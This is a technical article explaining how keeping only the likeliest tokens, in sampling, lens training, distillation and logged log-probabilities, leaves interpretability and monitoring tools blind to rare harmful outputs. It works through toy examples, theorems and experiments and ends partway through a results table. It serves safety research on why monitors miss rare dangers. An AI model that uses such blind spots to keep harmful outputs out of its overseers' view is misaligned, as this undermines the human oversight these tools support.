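# How keeping only the likeliest tokens can hide rare harmful outputs from interpretability tools

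## Token probabilities, truncation and rare outputs

A language model produces text one token at a time. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, which usually holds tens of thousands of tokens or more. Most of them are very unlikely at any given step, so engineers and researchers often keep only the few most likely tokens, which is called truncation.

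Truncation is routine in text generation. It also appears in interpretability tools, the software researchers use to work out how a model arrives at its outputs. The dropped tokens hardly affect a picture of what a model normally does, but they may matter a good deal to someone who wants to know whether the model will help with a crime once in a million answers.

### From logits to whole answers

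The model computes a raw score, or logit, for each token, and the softmax function turns these logits into probabilities. Softmax raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit, then divides each result by the sum of all the results. This gives the next-token distribution, a list of positive numbers that add up to one. Softmax never gives exactly zero, so even tokens that would be absurd or dangerous in context keep some probability.

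Take a toy vocabulary of five tokens, with invented logits, and the prompt "To make the dough, mix the flour with".

| Token | Logit | Probability | After top-k, k = 3 | After top-p, p = 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| water | 4 | 64.35% | 66.5% | 73.1% |
| milk | 3 | 23.67% | 24.5% | 26.9% |
| yeast | 2 | 8.71% | 9.0% | 0 |
| oil | 1 | 3.20% | 0 | 0 |
| bleach | −3 | 0.06% | 0 | 0 |

Top-k truncation keeps the k likeliest tokens, here three. Top-p truncation, or nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of likeliest tokens whose probabilities sum to at least p. With p = 0.85, it keeps only water and milk, which together have a probability of 88 percent. The kept tokens are called the head, and the rest are the tail. The head's probabilities sum to less than one, so the procedure renormalizes them by dividing each by their total. Water remains 2.7 times as likely as milk, but bleach, which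 had about one chance in 1,700 of being sampled, now has none.

The tail mass is the total probability of the dropped tokens, which is 3.3 percent for the top-k column and 12 percent for the top-p column. It is a poor guide to danger because nearly all of the 3.3 percent comes from "oil", and the total would barely change if "bleach" were a tenth as likely.

A whole answer, or completion, has a probability too. It is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one taken given the prompt and all the tokens before it:

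P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ given x₁) × … × P(xₙ given x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

*The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that sampling tokens one at a time from the full distributions follows this rule exactly, so whole answers appear as often as the model's probabilities imply. Greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token, does not preserve these frequencies.

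A completion's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it shrinks quickly with length. Twenty tokens with a probability of one half each make a completion rarer than one in a million, even though none of the tokens is unlikely. Almost any particular long answer is this improbable, so a safety researcher needs the combined probability of all the harmful answers to a prompt. Whether top-k truncation removes a rare completion depends on why it is rare. Truncation keeps the twenty-token completion because each token is among the k most likely at its step, but it removes a completion that begins with an unlikely token such as "bleach", even if every later token is nearly certain.

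### Why decoders drop unlikely tokens

Truncation is usually meant to improve the quality of generated text. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) generated text with OpenAI's GPT-2 Large. Searching for the most probable continuation produced repetitive loops, while sampling from the complete distribution produced text that drifted into nonsense. They attributed the nonsense to an "unreliable tail" of tens of thousands of tokens that are individually improbable but too probable in aggregate. If the tail holds only 3.3 percent of the probability at each step, 200 tokens of text will contain six or seven tail tokens on average, and each one becomes part of the context for everything after it.

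Holtzman and colleagues proposed top-p because no single k suits every step. When hundreds of next words are reasonable, a small k makes the text bland. When only one or two are reasonable, a large k lets in unsuitable tokens, and renormalization then raises their probabilities.

*Truncation Samplers Are Nested* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) counts roughly a dozen truncation rules in use. Almost all of them keep the likeliest tokens down to some cutoff and differ only in where the cutoff falls. For example, epsilon sampling drops every token below a fixed probability, and min-p drops every token below a set fraction of the top token's probability. *Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees* (2026) repeats a more recent justification for truncation, that low-probability tokens tend to coincide with gaps in the model's knowledge.

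For some years truncation had little theory behind it. *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Finlayson, Koller and colleagues, 2023) supplied an argument that compares the model's distribution with the "true" distribution of the language, for which it takes internet text as a stand-in. If the model never puts the logarithm of a token's probability more than δ below the true value, every token has at least e^(−δ) times its true probability. Because probabilities sum to one, no token's probability can then exceed its true value by more than 1 − e^(−δ). A token that never occurs in real text therefore has a probability of at most 1 − e^(−δ), and a decoder that discards every token at or below this cutoff keeps only tokens with a true probability above zero. With δ = 0.01 the cutoff is about 1 percent.

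Hugging Face's *Generation*, the reference page for a widely used software library, lists suggested cutoffs from 0.0003 to 0.0009 for epsilon sampling. At 0.0009, the theorem's guarantee holds only if the model never underestimates a token's true probability by more than about 0.09 percent, and no real model is likely to be that accurate. The theorem is therefore better at explaining why a cutoff can help than at justifying the cutoffs people use.

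Finlayson and colleagues also show that a threshold necessarily discards some valid tokens along with the bad ones. They attribute part of the problem to the softmax bottleneck. A model computes its logits from an internal vector with far fewer dimensions than the vocabulary has tokens, so it cannot represent every possible distribution. Their sampler uses this limit to keep some unlikely tokens while rejecting likelier ones. In a pilot with GPT-2, human annotators preferred its text to that of a comparable threshold method by 43 percent to 38, with the rest ties. This work concerns resemblance to human writing, and a token that is valid English in its context can still begin a harmful answer.

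*The Truncation Blind Spot* (Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) ran human-written fiction, news and encyclopedia articles through five open models and measured how often the writer's next token fell outside the kept set. About 18 percent of tokens did with k = 10, and about 8 percent with k = 50 or p = 0.9. Content words were over-represented among the excluded tokens. Across the truncation rules tested, the share of human tokens excluded was close to the tail mass, which is evidence against the idea that the tail is mostly junk. The models were fairly small and none was recent, so the percentages may differ for current systems.

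Ordinary benchmarks would not reveal such losses. Khanbayov and Kurban compared eight pairs of truncation settings on school mathematics problems, coupling the random draws so that the two samplers in each pair produced identical text for as long as possible. In some pairs the texts still diverged about 99 percent of the time, yet no pair differed in accuracy by more than 2.4 percentage points. Hewitt, Manning and Liang (2022) wrote in *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* that their analysis made it very difficult to determine the kinds of text that truncation rules out.

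### Where truncation can enter

Truncation can happen when a model samples its answer, when researchers train a tool, when a tool selects which outputs to explain, and when software displays or stores results.

Researchers can easily truncate by accident when sampling. By default, Hugging Face's library keeps only the 50 likeliest tokens at each step (k = 50), unless the model's configuration file sets another value. The default for top-p is 1.0, which removes nothing. A researcher who turns on random sampling and changes nothing else may therefore never sample a token ranked below the top 50. Garcés Arias and colleagues acknowledge that library defaults could have made the truncation in their main set of generated texts stricter than the setting they chose.

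A lens converts a model's internal activation, the list of numbers at an intermediate point in its computation, into scores over the vocabulary. Researchers can use it to see which next tokens score highest at that point. Some lenses need no training. Others, such as the tuned lens that Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, learn an adjustment for each layer that brings the lens's output as close as possible to the model's final distribution. In this training, the model is called the teacher because it supplies the distribution to copy, and the lens is called the student.

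"Close" usually means a small Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a teacher distribution P and a student distribution Q it is

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(v) × log( P(v) / Q(v) )

where the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical. Each token counts in proportion to its probability under the teacher. If a student made bleach a hundred times too unlikely in the example above, the term for bleach would come to only 0.0027 (with natural logarithms), whereas a student that put water at 50 percent instead of 64 would have a term of 0.16.

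Computing this sum requires scoring the whole vocabulary at every position in the text, which takes a lot of memory. Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues (2026) therefore offer a top-k version in *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale*. It restricts both distributions to the teacher's k most likely tokens, renormalizes them and compares the results. They note that this changes the objective rather than just reducing the memory needed, because it ignores any probability either distribution places outside the set.

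A tool can also truncate when it selects which outputs to explain. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes attribution graphs, which are diagrams of the steps by which a model arrives at a chosen output token. The software package behind *Attribution graphs and circuit tracing for language model interpretability* by default sets a limit of ten output tokens and a threshold of 0.95 for their cumulative probability.

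Truncating probabilities when they are displayed or stored can discard information that earlier steps preserved. Belrose and colleagues trained their lens on complete distributions, but the figure that introduces it shows only the most likely token in each cell. In OpenAI's Java library, a token outside the twenty most likely gets the placeholder −9999.0 instead of its log probability, according to the reference page *Class ChatCompletionTokenLogprob.TopLogprob*. Anyone who saves those records can't tell later whether such a token had a probability of one in a thousand or one in a billion.

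Truncated sampling changes the system's behaviour. With k = 3, the model in the example cannot recommend bleach. The other cuts affect only what an observer sees. They are a concern for safety when someone uses a truncated tool to monitor a model that samples from its full distribution, or from more tokens than the tool covers.

### Rare answers and rare prompts

A harmful output can be rare because the model seldom gives it in reply to a particular prompt, or because few prompts lead to it.

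In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) study rare harmful answers to a fixed prompt. They estimate the probability that a judge, in their case another trained model, would label a randomly sampled answer harmful. A handful of test answers can easily miss a small risk of this kind, but anyone who sends the same prompt often enough will eventually get a harmful answer.

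*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) studies models that always output the token with the highest logit, so each prompt has exactly one result and the only randomness is in the choice of prompt. The paper specifies a distribution over inputs and estimates the probability that an input drawn from it makes the model output a given token. The probabilities in its tests are between one in a billion and one in 100,000. If a researcher draws n inputs and the probability is far below 1/n, the observed rate is almost always zero, so the researcher can't tell a probability of one in 10¹⁰ from one in 10²⁰.

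Truncation can hide a rare answer even on the prompt a researcher is examining, because the harmful token may be in the tail that a top-k tool leaves out. When a deterministic model gives a harmful answer only to a rare prompt, the harmful token is by definition the most likely one on that prompt. Even a tool that shows a single token would show it, but the researcher has to find the prompt first. Real deployments usually combine both cases, since prompts vary and most systems sample at random.

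Small probabilities become a practical concern because of the number of queries. Suppose a model receives a million queries a day and each has, independently, a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer. The expected number of harmful answers is 1,000,000 × 0.000001, or one a day. The chance of at least one on a given day is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.63

or about 63 percent, because some days bring none and others bring two or more. Angell and colleagues use the same figures in a footnote but treat this chance as roughly equal to the expected number, an approximation that works only when the expected number is well below one. The slip does not hurt their argument. Over a week the chance of at least one harmful answer is 99.9 percent, and people now query language models billions of times a day. At one billion queries the same failure rate means about a thousand harmful answers daily.

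A tester who samples a thousand answers from this model has about one chance in a thousand of seeing the failure. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once, the tester needs about three million samples. Angell and colleagues and Wu and Hilton therefore both use importance sampling, which draws from a distribution in which the event is more common and then corrects for the change.

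## Theory: what is lost when only the likeliest tokens are kept

Truncation acts on single tokens, so two equally improbable answers can fare quite differently.

### Rare completions and unlikely tokens

Suppose a harmful completion has eight tokens, each with a probability of 0.3 at its step. The whole completion then has a probability of 0.3⁸, or about 0.00007. Top-k truncation with k = 3 keeps all eight tokens, because at most two other tokens at each step can have a probability of 0.3 or more. Renormalization also makes the completion more likely. If the kept tokens hold 90 percent of the probability at each step, each 0.3 becomes 0.333, and the completion's probability more than doubles, to about 0.00015.

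If a completion opens with a token ranked 900th, which has a probability of 0.0001, and the remaining tokens then follow with a joint probability of 0.7, the completion also has a probability of 0.00007. But truncation with k = 512 removes it altogether.

A completion that survives truncation can still be hard to find. Listing the three most likely tokens at each of eight steps gives 3⁸ = 6,561 possible paths, and nothing in the lists marks the harmful one. A reader would have to sample answers or search the paths to find it. The other completion's first token is already missing from the first list.

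Most harmful answers can also be worded in many ways. At the 3.3 percent tail mass of the earlier dough example, only about one in 800 answers of 200 tokens would contain no tail tokens. But most tail tokens have likelier substitutes that lead to much the same text, so truncation need not remove nearly all harmful answers. It removes a whole category of answers only if every answer in that category contains a dropped token. This is most plausible when a single token settles what kind of answer follows, such as the first word of a reply that either refuses or complies.

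Shen, Chen and Mao (2026), in *When Top-K Misses the Decision*, measured the probability and rank of a harmless token of this kind. Their models can answer a user directly or emit a special token that starts a call to an external tool. On 500 prompts that needed a direct answer, the teacher gave this token a mean probability of 0.00000006. The teacher's 32 most likely tokens held 99.99 percent of the probability but included the tool token on only 0.4 percent of the prompts. The tool token's median rank was about 236, and it ranked below 1,086th on 1 percent of the prompts. Even the top 256 tokens excluded it on 48 percent of the prompts. In a second model family, the corresponding token was outside the top 256 on all 500 prompts.

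### Why renormalization leaves the tail mass free

The same kind of loss can occur in distillation, where researchers train a student model to copy a teacher model. With vocabularies of 128,000 to 262,000 tokens, many researchers keep only the teacher's k most likely tokens, and published values of k range from about 10 to 128. They renormalize both models' distributions over these tokens and minimize the KL divergence between the two. The top-k lens objective of Pettyjohn and colleagues has the same form.

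It is tempting to assume that renormalization takes care of the missing probability. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *The Gradient That Top-k Distillation Never Computes*, prove that it does not when the teacher alone determines which tokens to keep. The core of the argument needs only the softmax formula. If z(v) is the student's logit for a kept token v, its renormalized probability is

exp(z(v)) / Σ exp(z(u))

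where the sum runs over the kept tokens u. Adding the same number c to every kept logit multiplies the top and the bottom of this fraction by e^c, which cancels. The ratios among the kept tokens stay the same, and so does the truncated KL. In the complete distribution, however, all the kept tokens have become likelier or less likely relative to the tail.

Khanbayov and Kurban illustrate this with a vocabulary of twelve tokens and k = 4. The first student below matches the teacher exactly. The second has the same logits, but the four kept ones are each lower by ln 6, about 1.79.

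| | Kept tokens | Tail mass | Kept tokens, renormalized | Truncated KL | Full KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher and first student | 0.40, 0.20, 0.12, 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.50, 0.25, 0.15, 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| Second student | 0.20, 0.10, 0.06, 0.04 | 0.60 | 0.50, 0.25, 0.15, 0.10 | 0 | 0.335 |

Subtracting ln 6 divides the weight of the kept tokens by six, from 0.8 to 0.133. The tail's weight stays at 0.2, which is now 60 percent of the total. Each of the eight tail tokens is therefore three times as likely as under the teacher, but the truncated objective still indicates a perfect match. The full KL is 0.335 nats (the unit for natural logarithms).

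An identity in *RELAY* (2026) shows where the 0.335 comes from. If a is the teacher's total probability for the kept tokens, then

full KL = KL(head versus tail) + a × KL(within the head) + (1 − a) × KL(within the tail)

The "head versus tail" term compares only how each model divides its probability between the two groups. In the example, it equals 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.4) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.6) = 0.335, and the other two terms are zero. The truncated objective includes only the divergence within the head.

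### The two theorems

A real student computes all its logits from one hidden vector h, a list of d′ numbers, by multiplying h by a separate row of weights w(v) for each token, so it cannot set each logit independently. Khanbayov and Kurban prove theorems about how the loss changes as h changes. They assume that the kept set S is fixed at each position and does not depend on the student, and that truncation drops at least one token.

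Write T(h) for the truncated KL. The first theorem states that

T(h + η) = T(h) whenever η · (w(v) − w(u)) = 0 for all kept tokens v and u

The loss stays the same if h moves in a direction that leaves the differences among the kept logits unchanged. The k kept tokens have at most k − 1 independent differences, so at least d′ − k + 1 dimensions have no effect on the loss. With k = 64 and d′ = 2,048, the loss depends on at most 63 of the 2,048 dimensions. If k − 1 is at least d′, every direction may affect the loss.

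Tail mass generally does change along these free directions. Let Q be the student's distribution and m(Q) its tail mass. Let Δ(Q) be the average weight row of the kept tokens minus the average row of the tail tokens, each average weighted by the student's probabilities. The theorem then gives the gradient of the tail mass, meaning the direction and rate of its steepest increase:

∇m(Q) = −m(Q) × (1 − m(Q)) × Δ(Q)

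Moving along a free direction changes the tail mass to first order unless Δ(Q) happens to be orthogonal to that direction. Training doesn't necessarily raise or lower the tail mass, but if other influences change it along a free direction, the truncated objective does not correct the change.

The second theorem states exactly what the truncated gradient leaves out. Let F(h) be the full KL and P the teacher's distribution, and define Δ(P) with the student's weight rows but the teacher's probabilities. Then

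∇F(h) = ∇T(h) + m(P) × Δ(P) − m(Q) × Δ(Q)

The gradient of the full KL is the average weight row under the student minus the average under the teacher. Each average equals the average over the head minus the tail mass times Δ. The full gradient is therefore the difference between the two head averages, which is ∇T(h), plus the two tail terms. When training has brought ∇T(h) to zero, the tail terms can still give the full KL a nonzero gradient, which truncated training won't follow.

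### Other ways of handling the tail

These results depend on renormalizing both distributions over the same set. *ResOPD* (Yang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) finds the same zero gradient for the reverse KL, which swaps the two distributions and weights each token by its probability under the student. It also shows that if the sum runs over the kept tokens without renormalization, training raises every dropped logit even when the student already matches the teacher perfectly, because the student can lower the sum by moving probability from the kept tokens to the dropped ones.

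Truncating only the teacher has the opposite effect. In *Sparse Logit Sampling* (Anshumann, Zaidi and colleagues, 2025), the student spreads its probability over the whole vocabulary, while the target assigns zero to every token outside the top k. The gradient then pushes the student's probability for each dropped token towards zero.

Some researchers add a category to the comparison, a "ghost token" or tail bucket, which holds the total probability of the dropped tokens. This restores the head-versus-tail term of the identity but still omits the divergence within the tail.

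| What the objective compares | Push on a dropped token |
|---|---|
| Kept tokens, both distributions renormalized | None |
| Kept tokens, reverse KL without renormalization | Upward at a perfect match; otherwise either way |
| Truncated teacher with complete student, forward KL | Always downward |
| Kept tokens plus a tail bucket, forward KL | Same direction for all, in proportion to the student's probabilities |
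| Whole vocabulary, forward KL | Towards the teacher's probability for that token |

In the dough example, "oil" had a probability of 3.2 percent and "bleach" 0.06 percent, and both fell outside the top three. A student that swapped these two probabilities would output "bleach" in about one sample out of 31. The total in the tail bucket would still be correct, so an objective with k = 3 and a bucket would give this student a perfect score, even though the full KL would be about 0.13 nats.

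The choice between renormalization and a tail bucket also affects the student's entropy, a measure of how widely a distribution spreads its probability. In *Divergence controls entropy in distillation*, Zucchet and Linderman (2026) trained a toy model with a vocabulary of 64 tokens. When the teacher selected the kept tokens, keeping fewer of them gave students higher entropy early in training under renormalization, while a tail bucket held entropy roughly level. The pattern reversed when the student selected the tokens.

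### When the kept tokens determine everything

With enough kept tokens, the dropped ones follow from them. The teacher also computes its logits from a hidden vector, g, with d numbers. If u(v) is the teacher's weight row for token v and b(v) an optional constant, then for any two kept tokens

log( P(v) / P(r) ) = (u(v) − u(r)) · g + b(v) − b(r)

This is a linear equation in the unknown entries of g. Comparing each of the other kept tokens with one kept token r gives k − 1 equations. Solving for d unknowns takes d independent equations, so k must be at least d + 1. Once g is known, the weights give the probability of every token, including those that truncation dropped. With fewer kept tokens, many hidden vectors fit the same data but give the dropped tokens different probabilities.

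The calculation needs the teacher's weights, so someone who sees only a list of probabilities can't do it. The weight rows of the kept tokens must also differ in enough independent ways, and no change in g may shift all the logits equally, since softmax gives the same probabilities after such a shift.

The threshold was already known from work on extracting the output layers of models. Khanbayov and Kurban tested it on seven open models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 3 families, with d between 2,048 and 8,192. They reconstructed the distributions at 64 positions from the kept tokens alone. At k = d + 1, the median KL divergence between the true and reconstructed distributions was below 0.000001 for all seven models. The three Qwen3 models first fell below this level at k = d + 1. The two Llama models did so at k = d, which Khanbayov and Kurban attribute to the error dropping so steeply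 that it was already tiny by then. They did not test values of k below d + 1 on the two Gemma models.

The threshold of d + 1 tokens is 4,097 for a model with d = 4,096. The published distillation settings that Khanbayov and Kurban collected keep 14 to about 500 times fewer tokens than the thresholds for their models. With k = 256, the reconstruction for the smallest Qwen3 model had a KL divergence of 0.485. Storing the hidden vector itself takes less space than storing d + 1 probabilities and gives the same information. For Qwen3-8B, the hidden vector takes 8,192 bytes per position, compared with 1,536 for a top-256 list and 303,872 for all the logits.

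### Gradients and tail mass in real models

Khanbayov and Kurban tested the first theorem with Qwen3-8B as the teacher and Qwen3-0.6B as the student. At 256 positions in real text, they split each gradient into a part along the free directions and a part along the others. The free part of the truncated gradient was about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ of the whole, which is rounding error. For the gradient of the tail mass, the free part was 32 percent of the total length at k = 64, 17 percent at k = 256 and 0.27 percent at k = 1,024. Almost no free directions remained at k = 1,024 because the student's hidden vector has only 1,024 numbers. Even at k = 64, most of the tail-mass gradient lay in directions that the loss does depend on. Matching the head therefore changes the tail mass indirectly, but doesn't direct it towards the teacher's value.

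They then trained Llama-3.2-1B to copy Llama-3.1-8B for 500 steps with k = 256, repeating the run with six random seeds. The tail mass, meaning the probability outside the kept set, was 2.2 percent for the teacher and initially 5.0 percent for the student. With the truncated objective alone, the student's tail mass rose to 7.8 percent and was still rising when training ended. With the full KL, it fell to 4.7 percent and levelled off. *Tail-Aware Top-k On-Policy Distillation* (2026) also reports that tail probability and entropy drift upward when a renormalized top-k objective trains a student on its own generated text.

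Distillation recipes usually add a cross-entropy term, which rewards the student for giving a high probability to the token that comes next in the text. With this term, the truncated student ended at 5.4 percent and the other student at 4.7 percent. The gap between them was about a quarter of what it was without the term, but the truncated student still ended further from the teacher than it started.

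Which tokens gained probability matters for safety. Khanbayov and Kurban found the extra mass mostly on common fragments that begin many words, such as "re", "pre" and "un", and found no rare tokens near the top of the list. The experiment shows that truncated training can let the total tail mass drift, but it gives no evidence that any unusual or dangerous token became more likely.

A larger k reduces the drift. The final gap between the student's tail mass and the teacher's was 0.279 at k = 16, 0.057 at k = 256 and 0.0046 at k = 4,096. Part of this decrease occurs because the tail shrinks as k grows.

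Truncation had the largest effect when the student generated the training text and the teacher scored it. At positions where the teacher was fairly certain of the next token, a student trained on the top 100 tokens ended with a full KL of 0.45, compared with 0.42 for one trained on the complete distribution. Where the teacher was uncertain, the figures were 4.03 and 0.59. A rare answer that begins at an uncertain step would therefore begin where truncation raised the KL most, although the experiment did not test for harmful content.

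Khanbayov and Kurban are cautious about the practical effects of truncation. On fixed training text, the choice of teacher and student changed the final KL by a factor of 1.9, while raising k from 64 to 1,024 changed it by a factor of only 1.13. For two Qwen3 teachers, students trained on the top 1,024 tokens predicted text slightly better than students trained on the complete distribution. Two of their advance predictions failed. They expected the truncated gradient to fall to zero in a long run while the full gradient levelled off above it, but the truncated gradient stalled well above zero and the full gradient kept growing. They also expected that how consistently the teacher ranks its tail tokens would predict when truncation helps or hurts, but it did not.

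The first theorem also weakens when training covers many positions. Each position has its own free directions, and with k = 64 and d′ = 2,048, no direction is free at every position once there are about 33 of them. The second theorem holds for the sum over positions, so the truncated objective still omits the tail terms. Neither theorem fully covers methods in which the student helps choose which tokens are kept. In the one reported comparison of such a method, the tail mass drifted less.

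### How little the full KL weighs a rare token

There is a standard argument that training on the complete distribution would solve the problem caused by truncation. Zucchet and Linderman note that the forward KL grows without limit as the student's probability for a token approaches zero while the teacher's stays above zero, which is why textbooks describe it as covering everything the teacher might produce. Zucchet and Linderman also prove that a student trained to an optimum with this objective has, on average, higher entropy than its teacher. When the student cannot match the teacher, it spreads its probability too widely.

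The growth is only logarithmic, however, and the token's probability under the teacher multiplies it. Suppose a model gives a dangerous token a probability of 0.000001 and a lens puts it at 0.000000001, a thousand times too low. The token's term in the full KL is

0.000001 × ln(1,000) ≈ 0.000007 nats

For comparison, the lens that Pettyjohn and colleagues trained on the full KL for the last layer of GPT-2 Small ended with a total divergence of 0.043 nats, about 6,000 times as much. This one token would add 0.01 nats only if the lens set the token's logit about 10,000 too low. The reverse KL is even smaller in this case, at about 0.000001 nats in total for the same error.

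The gradients are just as lopsided. Anshumann and colleagues show that the gradient of the full KL with respect to each logit is the student's probability minus the teacher's. For the underrated token, this is about −0.000001. If the student instead gave the token a probability of 0.1, the gradient would be about +0.1.

Training on the complete vocabulary is therefore good at correcting a student that makes a rare token too likely. Shen and colleagues saw this with the tool-call token, which their students used too readily. They trained with a symmetric variant of the KL, which pushed the token's logit down with an average strength of 0.04 when computed over the complete vocabulary, but only 0.000002 when computed over the teacher's top 32 tokens. This helps when deploying a student that is meant to behave like its teacher. A lens used for monitoring, however, mainly needs to avoid underrating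 dangerous tokens, since missing a danger is worse than raising a false alarm, and the full KL hardly penalizes underrating.

Sampling the tail does not change this weighting. Pettyjohn and colleagues offer a second objective that computes the head exactly and estimates the rest from randomly drawn tail tokens. It is an unbiased estimator of the full KL, meaning that its average over many repetitions equals the true value. By default it draws tail tokens in proportion to the teacher's probabilities. With 1,024 draws and a tail mass of 0.02, the expected number of times it draws the dangerous token at one position is

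1,024 × 0.000001 / 0.02 ≈ 0.05

or about once in twenty positions. Each time, the token adds (0.02 / 1,024) × ln(1,000), or about 0.000135 nats. Multiplying this by the expected number of draws gives 0.000007 again. The estimate is right on average, and what it estimates is a quantity in which the token hardly counts.

Researchers could sample rare tokens more often by changing the proposal, the distribution that importance sampling draws from, and this might make the estimate less noisy. But the reweighting shrinks the contribution of each draw to match, so a rare token's average influence on training would stay the same. To increase that influence, researchers would have to change the objective, for instance by adding a penalty for errors on a list of dangerous tokens.

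Some older evidence suggests that training over the whole vocabulary leaves rare text poorly modelled. *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling* (2022) compared models with artificial target languages whose true probabilities were known. The models underestimated the probability of sequences from the target language, more so for rarer sequences, and overestimated the probability of rare ill-formed ones. Ordinary language-model training amounts to minimizing the forward KL from samples of text, so the result fits the arithmetic above, but some of the error could come from the models having seen few examples of rare sequences.

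### Why average metrics barely change

Entropy is another common summary of a model's output, and software often computes it from a short list of probabilities. Meng, Zhao and Run (2026), in *AdaKP*, use it to choose hints for training a model on mathematics problems, favouring hints that make the model more certain how to begin. Their software returns only the 20 likeliest tokens at each step, so they renormalize these and compute the entropy of the result. They prove a limit on how far this estimate can fall below the true entropy. With a tail mass of ε and a vocabulary of |V| tokens,

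true entropy − truncated entropy ≤ ε × ln|V| + H₂(ε)

where H₂(ε) = −ε ln ε − (1 − ε) ln(1 − ε) is the entropy of a two-way choice between head and tail. The bound follows from an exact formula for the difference:

H₂(ε) + ε × (entropy within the tail − truncated entropy)

How probability is spread among the tail tokens affects the full entropy only through the tail's own entropy, which is multiplied by ε, the tail's total probability. The entropy computed after truncation never exceeds the full entropy, because renormalization moves probability from the least likely tokens to likelier ones, which can only make the distribution more concentrated.

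Meng and colleagues observed tail masses of up to about 0.05. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, the bound is then about 0.8 nats. They point out that even its first term, 0.6 nats, exceeds the typical difference between two hints. The bound is much tighter when the tail is small. If the kept tokens hold 99.99 percent of the probability, as they did in the prompts of Shen and colleagues, the truncated entropy is at most about 0.002 nats too low. The bound is the same whether the tail contains spelling variants or the first word of instructions for a crime.

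Calculating the entropy from all the tokens would not help much either. If a harmful token's probability rose from one in a million to one in a thousand, the entropy of the complete distribution would change by less than 0.01 nats. An entropy monitor would be unlikely to distinguish this change from the normal variation between one word and the next.

An average KL can hide even larger errors. In one check, Khanbayov and Kurban built an artificial model with random weights, a vocabulary of 4,000 tokens and d = 64, and reconstructed its distribution from 64 kept tokens, one short of the threshold. The KL was only 0.034, but the largest error in any token's log probability was 10.2, which means that token's probability was off by a factor of about 27,000. When they stored the hidden vector of a real model, Qwen3-1.7B, with 8 bits per number, the KL was 0.0002 and the largest error was 0.094,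 so no token's probability was off by more than about 10 percent. Someone choosing a tool to find rare outputs would need to know the largest error, or the error on particular dangerous tokens, as well as the average.

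## Controlled experiments: training on truncated and on complete distributions

The theory predicts that truncated training causes errors in the tail, but the size of these errors depends on the model, the data and the length of training. Pettyjohn and colleagues provide the most direct evidence about interpretability tools. They trained the same lenses on the same models with both truncated and complete objectives. Similar experiments on student models are less relevant to interpretability, but they measure behaviour more directly.

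### Two cheaper objectives for a lens

Pettyjohn and colleagues' software, OmniLens, attaches lenses at up to six points in each layer of a model. Each lens adjusts the activation at its point and passes the result through the model's own output layer, which stays fixed. With Llama 3 8B on a 40-gigabyte processor, training the lenses on complete distributions ran out of memory beyond 2,048 tokens of context, but the two objectives that need less memory still worked at 4,096.

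Let P be the model's next-token distribution, Q the lens's distribution and H the head, the k likeliest tokens under P. The top-k objective is

D(top-k) = Σ P_H(v) × log( P_H(v) / Q_H(v) )

where the sum runs over the head, and P_H and Q_H are P and Q renormalized over it.

The other objective, Top-k+IS (for importance sampling), computes the head exactly and samples the tail. It draws n tail tokens t₁, …, tₙ from a proposal R:

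D(sampled tail) = Σ P(v) × log( P(v) / Q(v) ) + (1/n) × Σ ( P(tᵢ) / R(tᵢ) ) × log( P(tᵢ) / Q(tᵢ) )

The left-hand sum runs over the head and the right-hand sum over the n draws. Nothing is renormalized here.

To see why this estimator is unbiased, take a single draw. It picks tail token v with probability R(v), so its average contribution is

Σ R(v) × ( P(v) / R(v) ) × log( P(v) / Q(v) ) = Σ P(v) × log( P(v) / Q(v) )

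with both sums over the tail. R cancels, provided that it is above zero wherever P is. The right-hand side is exactly the part of the full KL that the head leaves out. Averaging n draws doesn't change the expected value, and the head involves no randomness, so the whole expression equals the full KL on average. The same goes for its gradient, because only Q depends on the lens's parameters. The draws and their weights do not.

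In the dough example with k = 3, the tail contains "oil" at 3.20 percent and "bleach" at 0.06 percent. Suppose a lens gives oil half its correct probability and bleach a hundredth. By default, OmniLens draws tail tokens in proportion to P, so every draw has a weight equal to the tail mass, 0.0326. A draw of oil then gives 0.0326 × ln 2 = 0.023, and a draw of bleach gives 0.0326 × ln 100 = 0.150. Since 98.2 percent of draws are oil and 1.8 percent are bleach, they average 0.025, the true value for the tail, although no single draw gives that value.

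The estimator saves less memory than top-k truncation because it uses the lens's true probability, Q(v), which depends on the logits of the whole vocabulary. OmniLens computes these logits in batches and keeps only their running total. In a small artificial test, Pettyjohn and colleagues averaged the sampled-tail gradient over 4,000 repetitions and came within 0.2 percent of the full gradient, while the top-k gradient was off by 63 percent. They point out that only the raw gradients are guaranteed to be unbiased. Training software then clips and rescales them in nonlinear ways, so the updates may be biased.

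### Results on GPT-2

For each objective, Pettyjohn and colleagues trained a lens for each of the 12 layers of GPT-2 Small for 1,000 steps. They then measured the full KL between the model and each lens on new text. In the table, "early layers" means the first four.

| Objective | Tokens scored | KL, final layer | KL, mean | KL, early layers | Peak memory (GB) | Thousand tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
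| Full KL | all 50,257 | 0.043 | 0.600 | 1.019 | 16.3 | 60.8 |
| Top-k | 256 | 0.054 | 1.053 | 1.893 | 4.7 | 96.5 |
| Top-k | 512 | 0.050 | 0.903 | 1.631 | 4.8 | 54.6 |
| Top-k | 1,024 | 0.046 | 0.780 | 1.413 | 5.0 | 28.9 |
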